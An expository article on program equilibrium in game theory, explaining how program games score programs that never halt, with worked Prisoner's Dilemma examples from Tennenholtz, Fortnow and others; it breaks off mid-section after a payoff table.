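# How Program Games Score Programs That Never Halt

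## Why a game between programs needs a rule for programs that never halt

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and outputs an action for its player. The model suits situations in which the parties can inspect one another's decision procedures before anyone acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents with readable source code.

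A program halts if it finishes running and outputs an action, and loops if it never does. If a program loops, the players' payoffs are undefined unless the definition of the game says what happens. Ordinary games don't have this problem. The part of a program game's definition that deals with it is called the non-halting rule.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played directly

The programs output actions in an ordinary game, called the base game. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The example throughout is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs below. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

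| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) both use these numbers. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a conversation with Filan, Oesterheld makes them easy to remember by describing each player as either adding 1 to their own payoff or adding 3 to the other player's. Two cooperators each receive 3, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, which is 1 from their own move and 3 from the cooperator's.

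A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the base game, if the opponent cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, while cooperating earns 3q. The player therefore defects, and the opponent minimizes the player's payoff by setting q to zero. This makes the minimax payoff 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection.

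### The same game, played through programs

We write p(r) for the action that program p outputs after reading program r. If the players submit p and r, the actions are p(r) and r(p), and the payoffs come from the table. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write this as one line of Python that gives each program the other's source code and returns the two results. The simplest programs ignore their input. One always cooperates and another always defects, and if they play each other, their owners get 0 and 4 respectively. If these were the only two programs available, the program game would be the same as the base game.

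A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. The term comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but the idea is older. Howard had already worked it out for this game in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and noted as his paper went to press that R. Preston McAfee had reached it independently in 1984.

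Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium. All three authors found that the following program forms another one:

```
if the other program is identical to this program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this identity-checking program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so the identity checker defects, and the deviating player gets 1 if their program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so neither player deviates. The identity checker also halts against every opponent, because comparing two finite texts takes a finite number of steps.

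The program needs its own text to compare against. Either the game supplies it, or the author writes a program that can reproduce its own text, called a quine. Howard printed a working example, 37 lines of BASIC in which the second half repeats the first half as data.

Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of the identity checker and five programs that always defect each play everyone else once. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects faces defection in all nine games and scores 9. An identity checker scores 3 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. (Howard's own table gives only 2 for mutual cooperation, so he reports 13 against 9.) Tennenholtz extended the construction to other games by having the programs hold any deviator to the minimax payoff. This gives a folk theorem, a result that describes which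 payoffs can occur in equilibrium.

### The trouble with comparing text

The identity checker's weakness is that it treats two programs as different whenever their text differs, even if they follow the same rule. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line produces a program that works the same way but fails the comparison. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which is the same rule in a different order. When this program plays the original, both defect and each player gets 1.

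Players can agree on a program text if they talk beforehand, but probably not if they write their programs separately, perhaps at different times and for a game more complicated than two-by-two. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

Howard suggested one patch, which was to compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could recognise each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers another, a list of approved texts, but rejects it because somebody has to work out in advance, outside the program, which texts belong on it.

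A player cares about how the other program will act, which its own program can find out by proof or by simulation. The program by Barasz and colleagues searches for a formal proof that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. Cooper and colleagues object that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. A program can still simulate the network by running it. Simulation also gives the same treatment to any two programs that act alike, which the identity checker fails to do.

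Critch and colleagues argue that a well-designed proof search can be more efficient than mutual simulation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on proof-based programs because naive mutual simulation can recurse forever.

### The plain copier

The simplest simulating program has two instructions:

```
run the opponent's program with this program as its input
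play whatever action comes out
```

The plain copier runs its opponent's program and makes whatever move the run returns. Against a program that always cooperates, the run returns "cooperate" at once, so the copier cooperates and each player gets 3. If the opponent always defects, the copier defects too, and each player gets 1. The identity checker also defects against the copier, because their texts differ, so the copier defects in that game as well.

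The two actions match in all three pairings. The same is true against any opponent that halts and does not use random numbers, because the copier runs the same program on the same input as the game does. Such an opponent can score 3 or 1, but never the 4 that comes from exploiting a cooperator, so its best reply is to cooperate. Oesterheld says in the interview that the copier would work well if one player submitted it first and the other then chose a reply.

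In a program game, though, the players submit at the same time, and a copier on one side is not enough. If Player 2 submits the program that always cooperates, Player 1 does better to replace the copier with a program that always defects and collect 4. Cooperation needs something on both sides that answers defection with defection, and the natural candidate is a second copier. Here is what happens when Player 1 and Player 2 both submit one:

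1. The game starts Player 1's copier with Player 2's copier as its input.
2. The first instruction starts a run of Player 2's copier, with Player 1's copier as its input.
3. The first instruction of that run starts a new run of Player 1's copier, with Player 2's copier as its input. This is step 1 again, one level deeper.

Every run waits for the run it has just started, so none ever reaches its second instruction or outputs an action. The same thing happens when the game separately runs Player 2's copier. Howard described this infinite regress in 1988, and Barasz and colleagues give it as the reason a "natural-seeming" strategy fails.

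When two copiers play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the instruction to match the opponent, but the programs contain no step that picks one. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, look for such self-consistent pairs of actions directly, without running the programs against each other. Barasz and colleagues reply that many interesting cases have several consistent pairs or none, so the approach does not give an algorithm. For example, there is no consistent pair when a copier plays a program that runs its opponent and does the reverse.

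### What the payoff table leaves out

Fortnow treats "no output" as a third result, written ⊥. Each program can then cooperate, defect or produce no output, which makes nine combinations for two players. The table above covers four of them. It has no entry for the four in which one program loops while the other cooperates or defects, or for the one in which both loop.

These gaps matter even for players who would never submit a looping program. Checking that a set of programs is an equilibrium means comparing each player's payoff with the payoff from every alternative, and some alternatives loop. Suppose both players submit identity checkers, and then one switches to a program that only loops. The other player's identity checker still halts, and defects. If the rule gives the looping player 0, that player loses by switching, and cooperation remains an equilibrium. If the rule gave more than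 3, the player would gain by switching, so cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

The organiser of the game can't avoid the question by rejecting all looping programs beforehand and admitting the rest. Particular looping programs are often easy to identify, such as those with an obvious instruction to repeat forever, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that it has no general solution.

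Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program halts against a given opponent. A player could then write a program that applies the checker to itself and its current opponent and does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "halts", the program enters an endless loop. If the checker outputs "loops", the program cooperates and stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Running the program cannot show that it never halts either, because a run that has lasted a billion steps may end on the next one.

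The organiser of a program game also has to look at programs in combination. Duclaux and colleagues call a set of programs mutually halting if every program in the set halts on every program in the set. The program that always cooperates, the program that always defects and the identity checker form such a set. Adding the plain copier makes the property fail because the copier loops when paired with itself, although every other pairing halts.

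Since the organiser cannot filter out every loop, the definition of the game has to deal with loops in some other way. Authors have used five kinds of rule:

- Allow only programs that halt, as Tennenholtz does by using a programming language without loops.
- Give a looping program the worst payoff, which in Fortnow's model is zero.
- Count a looping program as having taken a default action, for which Oesterheld's 2022 note suggests defection.
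- Leave non-halting pairs out of the comparison, so that a player's alternatives include only programs that halt against the opponent's, as Cooper and colleagues do.
- Cut programs off at a time limit, which Howard thought necessary to make the rules of his tournament precise.

### When a simulating program is safe

A simulating program is safe, in the sense used from here on, if it passes two tests.

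A program passes the halting test if it halts both against copies of itself and against the other programs it is likely to meet. Programs that use random numbers need only halt almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The plain copier fails against its own copy. The best-known fix is the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise acts like the plain copier.

The exploitation test is whether an opponent can gain by making the program loop. A simulator such as the plain copier is vulnerable because it runs its opponent's program, while the identity checker only reads it. If the opponent's program loops, the copier loops too, so the opponent's author effectively decides whether the copier ever outputs an action. This allows looping threats, in which an author writes a program to run forever unless the other player acts as the author wants. In part of their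 paper, Cooper and colleagues restrict the programs they consider to keep them from "strategically not halting".

The minimax payoff is a baseline for judging such threats. With ordinary punishments, an opponent in this Prisoner's Dilemma can force a player's payoff no lower than 1. A looping threat may be able to force a player to accept less than 1, depending on what the non-halting rule awards each side if the threat is carried out. The same simulator can therefore pass the exploitation test under one rule and fail it under another.

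## A language in which every program halts: Tennenholtz (2004)

Tennenholtz dealt with looping programs by choosing a programming language that cannot express them. The language has no instruction that repeats earlier steps and none that runs another program. Every valid program therefore outputs an action, so the payoff table of the base game covers every case.

### The instructions

An appendix to his paper sets out the grammar, meaning the rules for building valid programs out of smaller pieces. The main pieces are:

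- An assignment, which stores an action under a name, as in X(1,2) := (0, 1).
- DO, which plays an action and ends the program.
- IF, THEN and ELSE, which test a condition and continue with one of two smaller programs.

An action here is a list of probabilities, one for each move in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DO(1, 0) cooperates for certain, DO(0, 1) defects for certain, and DO(0.5, 0.5) tosses a fair coin. A condition tests whether two items are equal or unequal. The items can be program texts, player numbers or actions. P1 stands for the text of Player 1's program, MY PROGRAM for the program's own text, and MY INDEX for the number of the player who submitted it. The identity checker is then very short:

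```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0)
ELSE DO(0, 1)
```

A program only moves forward through its text, so one with 50 instructions takes at most 50 steps. It could still reach its end without playing anything, for example if one branch of an IF contains no DO. The computer therefore executes a program only if every branch leads to a DO that has an action to play. This check is trivial, as Tennenholtz says, because a program has finitely many branches and the organiser can follow each one to its end.

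### A folk theorem from comparing texts

Tennenholtz uses this small language to prove his folk theorem. The payoffs that occur in program equilibria are exactly those that the players can produce by randomizing independently and that give each player at least their minimax payoff.

Suppose Player 2 always cooperates and Player 1 cooperates half the time. Player 1 expects 3.5 and Player 2 expects 1.5. Both exceed the minimax payoff of 1, so some program equilibrium produces this outcome. If instead Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates a quarter of the time, Player 1 expects 0.75, which is below the minimax payoff, so no program equilibrium produces that outcome.

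The proof uses one program that all n players submit. It starts by storing an agreed action for each player. It also stores, for each player, the actions with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. The rest works as follows:

```
if Player 1 is someone else and P1 differs from my text:
    play my part in punishing Player 1
if Player 2 is someone else and P2 differs from my text:
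    play my part in punishing Player 2
(and so on, up to Player n)
otherwise play my agreed action
```

The language has no loops, so the program must include the check n times. If everyone submits this program, all the texts match and everyone plays the agreed action. If one player submits anything else, the others' programs find the mismatch and play their parts in the punishment. The deviator then gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the agreed payoff, so nobody gains by deviating.

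The theorem also requires the converse, that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. The printed proof does not spell this out, but it follows because the other players' programs can analyse a text only by testing whether it equals one of the submitted texts. They therefore respond in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. A player can write such a text (a superfluous assignment is enough to make it new) and have it play the best reply to that response, which by definition earns at least the minimax payoff.

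Each program in this construction makes at most n − 1 comparisons of program texts and then plays a stored action. No program runs another, so none has to wait for another to finish.

The equilibria are fragile, though, because they depend on the programs' text being identical. Suppose three players want the same agreement but submit this program with slightly different spacing. Player 1 finds that Player 2's text differs and punishes Player 2, while Players 2 and 3 both punish Player 1, so none of them carries out the agreement.

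### Other languages and faulty programs

Tennenholtz covers programs outside this language in two footnotes. In one, he allows other languages, provided that each program is certain to reach a DO "regardless of other players' programs", not just against the opponents one expects to meet.

The other footnote concerns faulty programs, which break the grammar or fail to select an action. The computer does not execute them. Their owner receives a very bad payoff, and every other player receives a very good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, payoffs of −1 for the owner and 5 for the opponent would be enough.

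The inequality sign in the printed formula for the owner's payoff is reversed. The formula makes this payoff higher than any in the base game, but the payoff is described as "highly negative" in the sentence before. Under the formula as printed, cooperation would break down, because either player could get more than 4 by switching from mutual cooperation to a faulty program.

With the sign corrected, a player can't gain or hurt an opponent by submitting a faulty program. The rule also stops players from threatening to loop. A program that loops unless its opponent cooperates never chooses an action against some opponents, so it counts as faulty, and the computer rejects it before the threat can take effect. But this depends on the organiser recognising faulty programs in advance, which is easy only because the language is so limited.

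### What happens to the plain copier

Suppose we add an instruction, RUN, to the language, which executes the opponent's program against one's own and returns the action it chooses. The plain copier is then a single line that plays whatever RUN returns. It halts against every program in the original language, since all of those halt. It runs forever against a second copier, even though neither program contains a loop instruction.

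The copier breaks the condition in the first footnote because it reaches its DO only if its opponent does. Fortnow sees the ban on loops as a way to avoid this regress, and instead uses a model that allows any program.

A better-designed language would not solve the problem. If every program in a language halts, the language cannot contain an interpreter for itself, meaning a program that takes the text of any program in the language and an input, and returns what that program outputs on that input. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give a short proof for functions on numbers, which carries over to games by replacing "add one" with "do the opposite":

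1. Suppose every program in the language halts on every input, and one of them is an interpreter. Given the texts of p and r, it returns p(r).
2. Write a program d that reads a text x, uses the interpreter to find out what x does when it reads its own text, and plays the opposite action. If the interpreter returns "cooperate", d defects, and otherwise d cooperates.
3. The program d needs only the interpreter and an IF statement, so it belongs to the language. It therefore halts on every input, including its own text.
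4. Let d read its own text. The interpreter correctly returns d(d), and d then plays the opposite of d(d). Its action would have to differ from itself, which is impossible, so the interpreter cannot exist.

This is called a diagonal argument because it depends on what each program does when it reads its own text. The contradiction doesn't arise in ordinary languages such as Python, because their programs can loop forever. One can write both the interpreter and d in Python, but when d reads its own text, it starts a run of itself on the same text, which starts another, and so on, so d never outputs an action.

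An always-halting language can contain an interpreter for a weaker one. For example, a player with a richer language could simulate any opponent written in Tennenholtz's. But no always-halting language allows a program that can simulate every opponent written in that same language, which the plain copier has to do when both players use one language.

### Ways around the diagonal argument

In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a small language in which every program halts. Computer scientists had long believed that the diagonal argument ruled out every kind of self-interpreter in such a language. Brown and Palsberg's encoding labels each program with its type, a description of what the program accepts and returns, and the type rules can reject the program d before anyone runs it. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's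 System T*, showed that practically any always-halting language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under their definition. He admitted that he had "abused the definition", and took his result as a sign that the field needed a better one.

This does not solve the copier's problem, because programs in a program game read one another as plain text. Ding and Zhang prove that the contradiction returns if the interpreter takes plain text and checks it for type errors itself, as practical interpreters do.

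A program can also simulate its opponent for a limited number of steps. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) wrote an evaluator for System T, another language in which every program halts, in System T itself. The evaluator takes an extra number, called fuel, that limits how much work it can do. With enough fuel it gives the right answer, but Brown also proves that no System T program can calculate from a program's text how much is enough. A player who simulates this way has to guess the amount and decide what to do if the fuel runs out.

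A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. *Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 preprint, includes Prisoner's Dilemma programs in Agda, a programming language for writing proofs. These programs output a statement that is true exactly when the program cooperates. The fair one outputs "there is a proof that my opponent cooperates with me". Turning this statement into a move requires a search for the proof, which is certain to end only if it has a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues build such a limit into the language. Like Tennenholtz, they fix a list of building blocks for programs. Their list includes a test for whether two texts are identical and a test for whether a statement has a proof of length at most k.

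### Why the organiser has to restrict the syntax

A more permissive rule would accept any program, in any language, that halts on every input, but the organiser couldn't always tell by inspection which programs qualify. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general test can determine whether a program halts against even one opponent, and here it must halt against infinitely many. Test runs can confirm that a program halts against the opponents tried, but not that it will halt against the next one.

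The organiser cannot even produce a complete list of the acceptable programs, however long it takes. Suppose a procedure lists exactly the always-halting programs as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and that all possible input texts are numbered too. A new program could then read text number i, run Tᵢ on that text and play the opposite action. It always halts, because every Tᵢ does. But it differs from T₁ on the first text, from T₂ on the second, and so on, so the list leaves out an always-halting program.

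Any workable entry rule that excludes every looping program must therefore also exclude some programs that always halt. Requiring a proof of halting with each submission ensures that every accepted program halts, but some programs that always halt have no such proof in the organiser's proof system. Restricting the syntax instead makes submissions easy to check but excludes more programs that always halt.

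Tennenholtz's grammar is stricter than it needs to be, because every program would still halt if the grammar allowed loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Programs could then do a lot of ordinary arithmetic and text processing, but by the diagonal argument, none could simulate every program in the language. Cooper and colleagues want simulating programs in the game, so they drop the restriction to programs that always halt and leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt against each other.

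### Conditions on what the other player does

van der Hoek and colleagues keep the idea of a small, finite language but replace the comparison of texts. They first consider comparing what two programs mean, so that rewording would not matter, and reject this because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. In their own language a program is a finite decision tree whose branches carry logical conditions on the players' actions. A player can write "I cooperate if and only if he cooperates" directly.

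The paper calls a combination of actions a coherent outcome if every player's action agrees with that player's own condition. The table shows the number of coherent outcomes for some pairs of conditions in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
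| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four combinations |

In the second row, two plain copiers meet, and their conditions don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. A plain copier at least never cooperates with a defector in any coherent outcome. But coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it doesn't favour mutual cooperation even though both players prefer it. If the two copiers play ten rounds and apply their conditions afresh in each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, coherent outcomes.

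Tennenholtz also translates the programs into logic programming, in which a computer derives facts from if-then rules. Under the standard interpretation, two players who each cooperate if the other does are left with no action, because each rule applies only once the other player's cooperation has been derived. This is close to what happens when the copiers run. Tennenholtz has to add a rule that each player takes exactly one action per round to recover the two coherent outcomes.

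Finding coherent outcomes can also take a long time. Checking a proposed outcome is quick, but deciding whether any exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

van der Hoek and colleagues do identify a class of programs that always yield exactly one coherent outcome. Draw an arrow from one decision to another whenever the second depends on the first. If the arrows never form a circle, one can settle the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on these, and continue until every action is fixed. Conditions about earlier rounds meet this requirement. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move, for example, cooperate throughout. In a one-shot game there is no previous move to copy, so if each player's condition refers to the other's action, the arrows form a circle and the guarantee no longer applies.

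## Zero payoff for looping and a discount for slow programs: Fortnow (2008)

Fortnow does not restrict the programming language, so players may submit programs that loop or simulate one another. The payoffs give players a reason to submit programs that halt. A program that loops earns its player 0, and a program that halts earns a little less with every step it takes.

### The payoff rule

Fortnow's game has two players, each with finitely many actions, and the base game has no negative payoffs. A program can be any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. C, Java or almost any other common language would work equally well. Each program receives its own text and its opponent's. Programs use no random numbers, but a player may choose at random which program to submit.

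Let δ be a number slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests 1 − 10⁻¹², or one minus a trillionth. The payoffs are then as follows, where t is the number of steps a player's own program takes:

- If both programs halt, each player receives their payoff from the base game times δᵗ.
- If both programs loop, both players receive 0.
- If Player 1's program halts and Player 2's loops, Player 2 receives 0. Player 1 receives the highest payoff that Player 1's action could earn against any action of Player 2, times δᵗ.
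- If Player 1's program loops and Player 2's halts, the same rule applies with the players swapped.

An output that is not an action in the base game counts as looping. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the following payoffs before the discount:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
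| Player 1 loops | 0, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

The rule fills in the five entries that Cooper and colleagues leave undefined and that Duclaux and colleagues exclude by assumption. Defecting immediately earns at least 1, minus a tiny discount, while looping always earns 0, so no player has a reason to loop.

A player who halts against a looping program gets 3 for cooperating, as if the other player had cooperated, and 4 for defecting. Fortnow's reason is that one player should not suffer because the other's program ran for a very long time or forever. For the same reason, each player's payoff is discounted only for their own program's steps. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, add that a player whose program finishes early can use the remaining time for something else.

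This protection covers only programs that halt. A program that simulates a looping opponent also loops, so its player gets 0. Fortnow says his results also hold for variants such as discounting by the two programs' total time, or giving the halting player the worst payoff for their action instead of the best.

### How the discount works

Economists commonly assume that people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. Fortnow applied this idea to computing time in a short conference talk, which he wrote up in *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Theorists usually use hard time limits. Under a one-hour limit, a program that takes an hour succeeds and one that takes 61 minutes fails. With a discount, the extra minute reduces the program's payoff only slightly.

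With Fortnow's δ, a program that takes a million steps loses about a millionth of its payoff. A program that takes a trillion steps keeps about 37%, so the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation shrinks to about 1.1. After ten trillion steps, almost nothing is left.

The right δ depends on the player's patience and the speed of their computer. Fortnow and Santhanam consider two players whose payoffs halve after one second. If one computer performs a million operations per second and the other a trillion, the discount per step is roughly a millionth for the first player and a trillionth for the second. Their model therefore allows a different discount for each player, while Fortnow's earlier model uses a single δ.

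Fortnow and Santhanam use the same payoffs for looping, and describe the 0 as discounting for infinite time. The payoff to the player who runs the slow program therefore shrinks towards 0 as the running time grows, and is exactly 0 if the program never halts.

The other player's payoff can still depend heavily on what a slow program eventually does, however long it has already run. Suppose Player 1 cooperates, and Player 2's program is still running after a thousand trillion steps. Player 2 will get almost nothing whatever happens next, but Player 1 gets 3 if the program loops or eventually cooperates, and 0 if it eventually defects. Because of the halting problem, the organiser has no general way to find out which will happen, so no procedure can calculate every payoff the rule defines.

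### Scoring two plain copiers

When two plain copiers play each other, both loop, so both players get 0. If Player 1 switches to a program that always cooperates, Player 2's copier cooperates too, and each player gets 3, less a tiny discount. Either player gains by switching, so two copiers are not a program equilibrium. The new pair of programs isn't an equilibrium either, because Player 2 would then rather defect.

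Fortnow's game excludes the ε-grounded FairBot because his programs can't use random numbers. If the game did allow it, the discount would lower its payoff for the time it spends on simulations. In their interview, Filan and Oesterheld estimate that two such programs start about 1/ε runs on average before one of them stops. If ε is one in a thousand and each run takes a thousand steps, the total is about a million steps, which would lower the payoff by about a millionth.

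### A program that simulates strangers and punishes them

Fortnow gets cooperation from a program that combines a text comparison with a simulation. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it amounts to this:

```
if the other program is the agreed one:
    cooperate
else:
    run the other program with this program as its input
    if it outputs an action:
        play whatever is worst for the other player, given that action
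```

If both players submit the agreed program, the comparison succeeds and both programs cooperate. Each player gets 3, less the discount for the time the comparison takes.

Now suppose Player 2 submits something else. Player 1's program runs it, and there are two possibilities:

1. Player 2's program halts. Player 1's program then knows its action and defects, which is the worst response for Player 2 in either case. Player 2 gets 1 at most.
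2. Player 2's program loops, and Player 2 gets 0. Player 1's program waits forever for the simulation to finish, so it loops too, and Player 1 also gets 0.

In both cases, Player 2 loses by deviating. Player 1 also loses in the second case, but equilibrium requires only that the deviating player not gain.

A player would do worse by skipping the comparison and cooperating immediately. This would save a few steps and so reduce the discount by a tiny fraction of a point, but it would also change the program's text. The other program would then simulate it, find that it cooperates, and defect, so the player would lose 3 points.

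The drawback is that this program can run forever against an opponent it doesn't recognise. If it plays a plain copier, each program runs the other, neither halts, and both players get 0. An identity checker would defect against the copier, and both players would get 1.

The same thing happens if two players submit Fortnow's program with slightly different spacing. The texts don't match, so each program simulates the other and both loop. Two identity checkers with different spacing would at least defect and earn 1 each. Fortnow's program therefore fails the halting test for simulating programs, even though it halts against an exact copy of itself.

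### A lower floor for punishment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the simulation adds nothing, because defecting is the harshest punishment whichever action the other player takes. The simulation matters in games where the best punishment depends on what the other player does.

In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails. Say Player 1 gets 2 if the choices match, Player 2 gets 2 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Without knowing Player 2's choice, Player 1 can best punish Player 2 by tossing a fair coin, which holds Player 2 to 1 on average. This is Player 2's minimax payoff and the lowest payoff that Tennenholtz's programs can enforce. A program that simulates Player 2's program can compute that choice and match it, so Player 2 gets 0.

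Player 2 can't escape by picking a program at random, because Player 1's program simulates whichever one Player 2 submits. Tossing a coin inside the program would help, since the toss in the simulation could differ from the toss in the real run, but Fortnow's programs cannot use random numbers.

The punishment therefore holds a deviator to the pure maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee with one definite action when the opponent chooses the response that hurts that player most. Fortnow's paper calls this floor both "pure minimax" and "pure maximin", and the printed formulas mix up the players' subscripts, but his programs enforce the maximin. The maximin payoff is never higher than the minimax payoff, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1.

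### The folk theorem

Fortnow's folk theorem starts from a target, which is any probability distribution over the pairs of actions in the base game. It has three conditions:

- No payoff in the base game is negative.
- Each player's highest possible payoff is above their floor. Fortnow calls this a non-empty interior.
- The target gives each player at least their floor on average.

If these hold, some program equilibrium gives both players payoffs as close to the target as one likes, when δ is close enough to 1. The payoffs only approximate the target because reading the other program takes time, and because there are more distributions than programs to produce them. The equilibrium itself is exact, so neither player can gain anything by deviating.

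In matching pennies, the two payoffs always add up to 2. Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees each player at least 1, so the split must be even. Under Fortnow's theorem, there is also an equilibrium in which Player 1 gets about 1.9 and Player 2 about 0.1, because Player 2 would get 0 by deviating.

The target can also require the players to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. They would like to meet at each café half the time, which gives them an average of 1.5 each. If they tossed separate coins to choose a café, they would miss each other half the time.

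In Fortnow's solution, each player writes a random bit, 0 or 1, into the text of their program. Each program reads both bits. If the bits are equal, both programs choose Player 1's favourite café, and otherwise both choose Player 2's. Neither player can change the odds by choosing a bit deliberately, because the other player's bit is still random. With longer strings of bits, the programs can produce probabilities other than one half. Fortnow adapted this technique from work on commitments by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), who call it a jointly controlled lottery.

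### When a player has nothing to lose

Fortnow uses the following game to show why the theorem needs a non-empty interior:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 plays down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can never get more than 1, and can always get 1 by playing up. The players could get average payoffs of 1 and 3 by playing (up, left) half the time and (down, right) the other half.

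With Fortnow's programs, Player 1 would have to spend time reading Player 2's program, which would reduce Player 1's payoff to slightly below 1. Player 1 does better to play up immediately, and Player 2 cannot punish this because playing up earns 1 whatever Player 2 does.

In any equilibrium near the target, Player 1's program must therefore act immediately, and it must play up at least some of the time for Player 2 to average 3. Player 2 then does better to play left every time, since left earns 5 instead of 4 when Player 1 plays up, and as much as right when Player 1 plays down. That leaves Player 1 no reason to play down, so the payoffs become 1 and 5, and no equilibrium comes close to 1 and 3. Tennenholtz's model, where computation time doesn't reduce payoffs, does have an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 3.

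Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, find a similar problem in a general model where players choose machines and pay for the complexity of what those machines do. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a machine that randomizes costs 2 and a machine that doesn't costs 1. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, which leaves each indifferent between the three moves. With the extra cost, a player does better to pick one move and save 1. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, so this version of the game has none.

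### The Largest Integer game

The discount can also create equilibria that the base game lacks. In the Largest Integer game, each player names an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100 and the other gets 0, or each gets 50 if they tie. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number. Tennenholtz's model has no equilibrium for it either, because a player can switch to a program that names a larger number than any stored in the other program as a punishment.

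In Fortnow's example, the players agree to submit a program that names 1 if its opponent is a copy of itself. If both submit it, each gets 50 minus a small discount. Against any other program, it simulates the opponent and names the next number up. A player who deviates with a program that names a million therefore faces a million and one, and gets 0. A player who deviates with a program that also simulates its opponent and adds one gets 0 too, because each program waits for the other and both loop.

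This depends on the programs being able to read each other. Fortnow and Santhanam analyse the same game with discounting but without access to the other program's text. They look for uniform equilibria, pairs of programs from which neither player gains by switching as the discount per step shrinks towards zero. Such equilibria exist, but both players get 0 in the limit in all of them, because they spend so long computing and writing down ever larger numbers that discounting reduces the prize to nothing.

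### Why zero has to be the worst payoff

Looping is worse for a player than halting only if halting gives a payoff above 0. Fortnow's chess example assigns 100 to a win, 50 to a draw and 1 to a loss, so that losing is better than playing forever.

With these payoffs and his δ, a player who searches for perfect play for more than about 4.6 trillion steps gets less than 1 even after winning, so resigning at once would have been better. Fortnow assumes that perfect play requires a far longer search and concludes that perfect play would not be an equilibrium. He expects players to search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, as people and chess programs do, but he doesn't prove this.

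In an ordinary game, it doesn't matter where zero falls on the payoff scale. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) restates the textbook result that adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the player's best responses and the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore changes neither when people play it directly.

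It makes a large difference under Fortnow's rule, which still pays 0 for looping. These are the new payoffs before the discount:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
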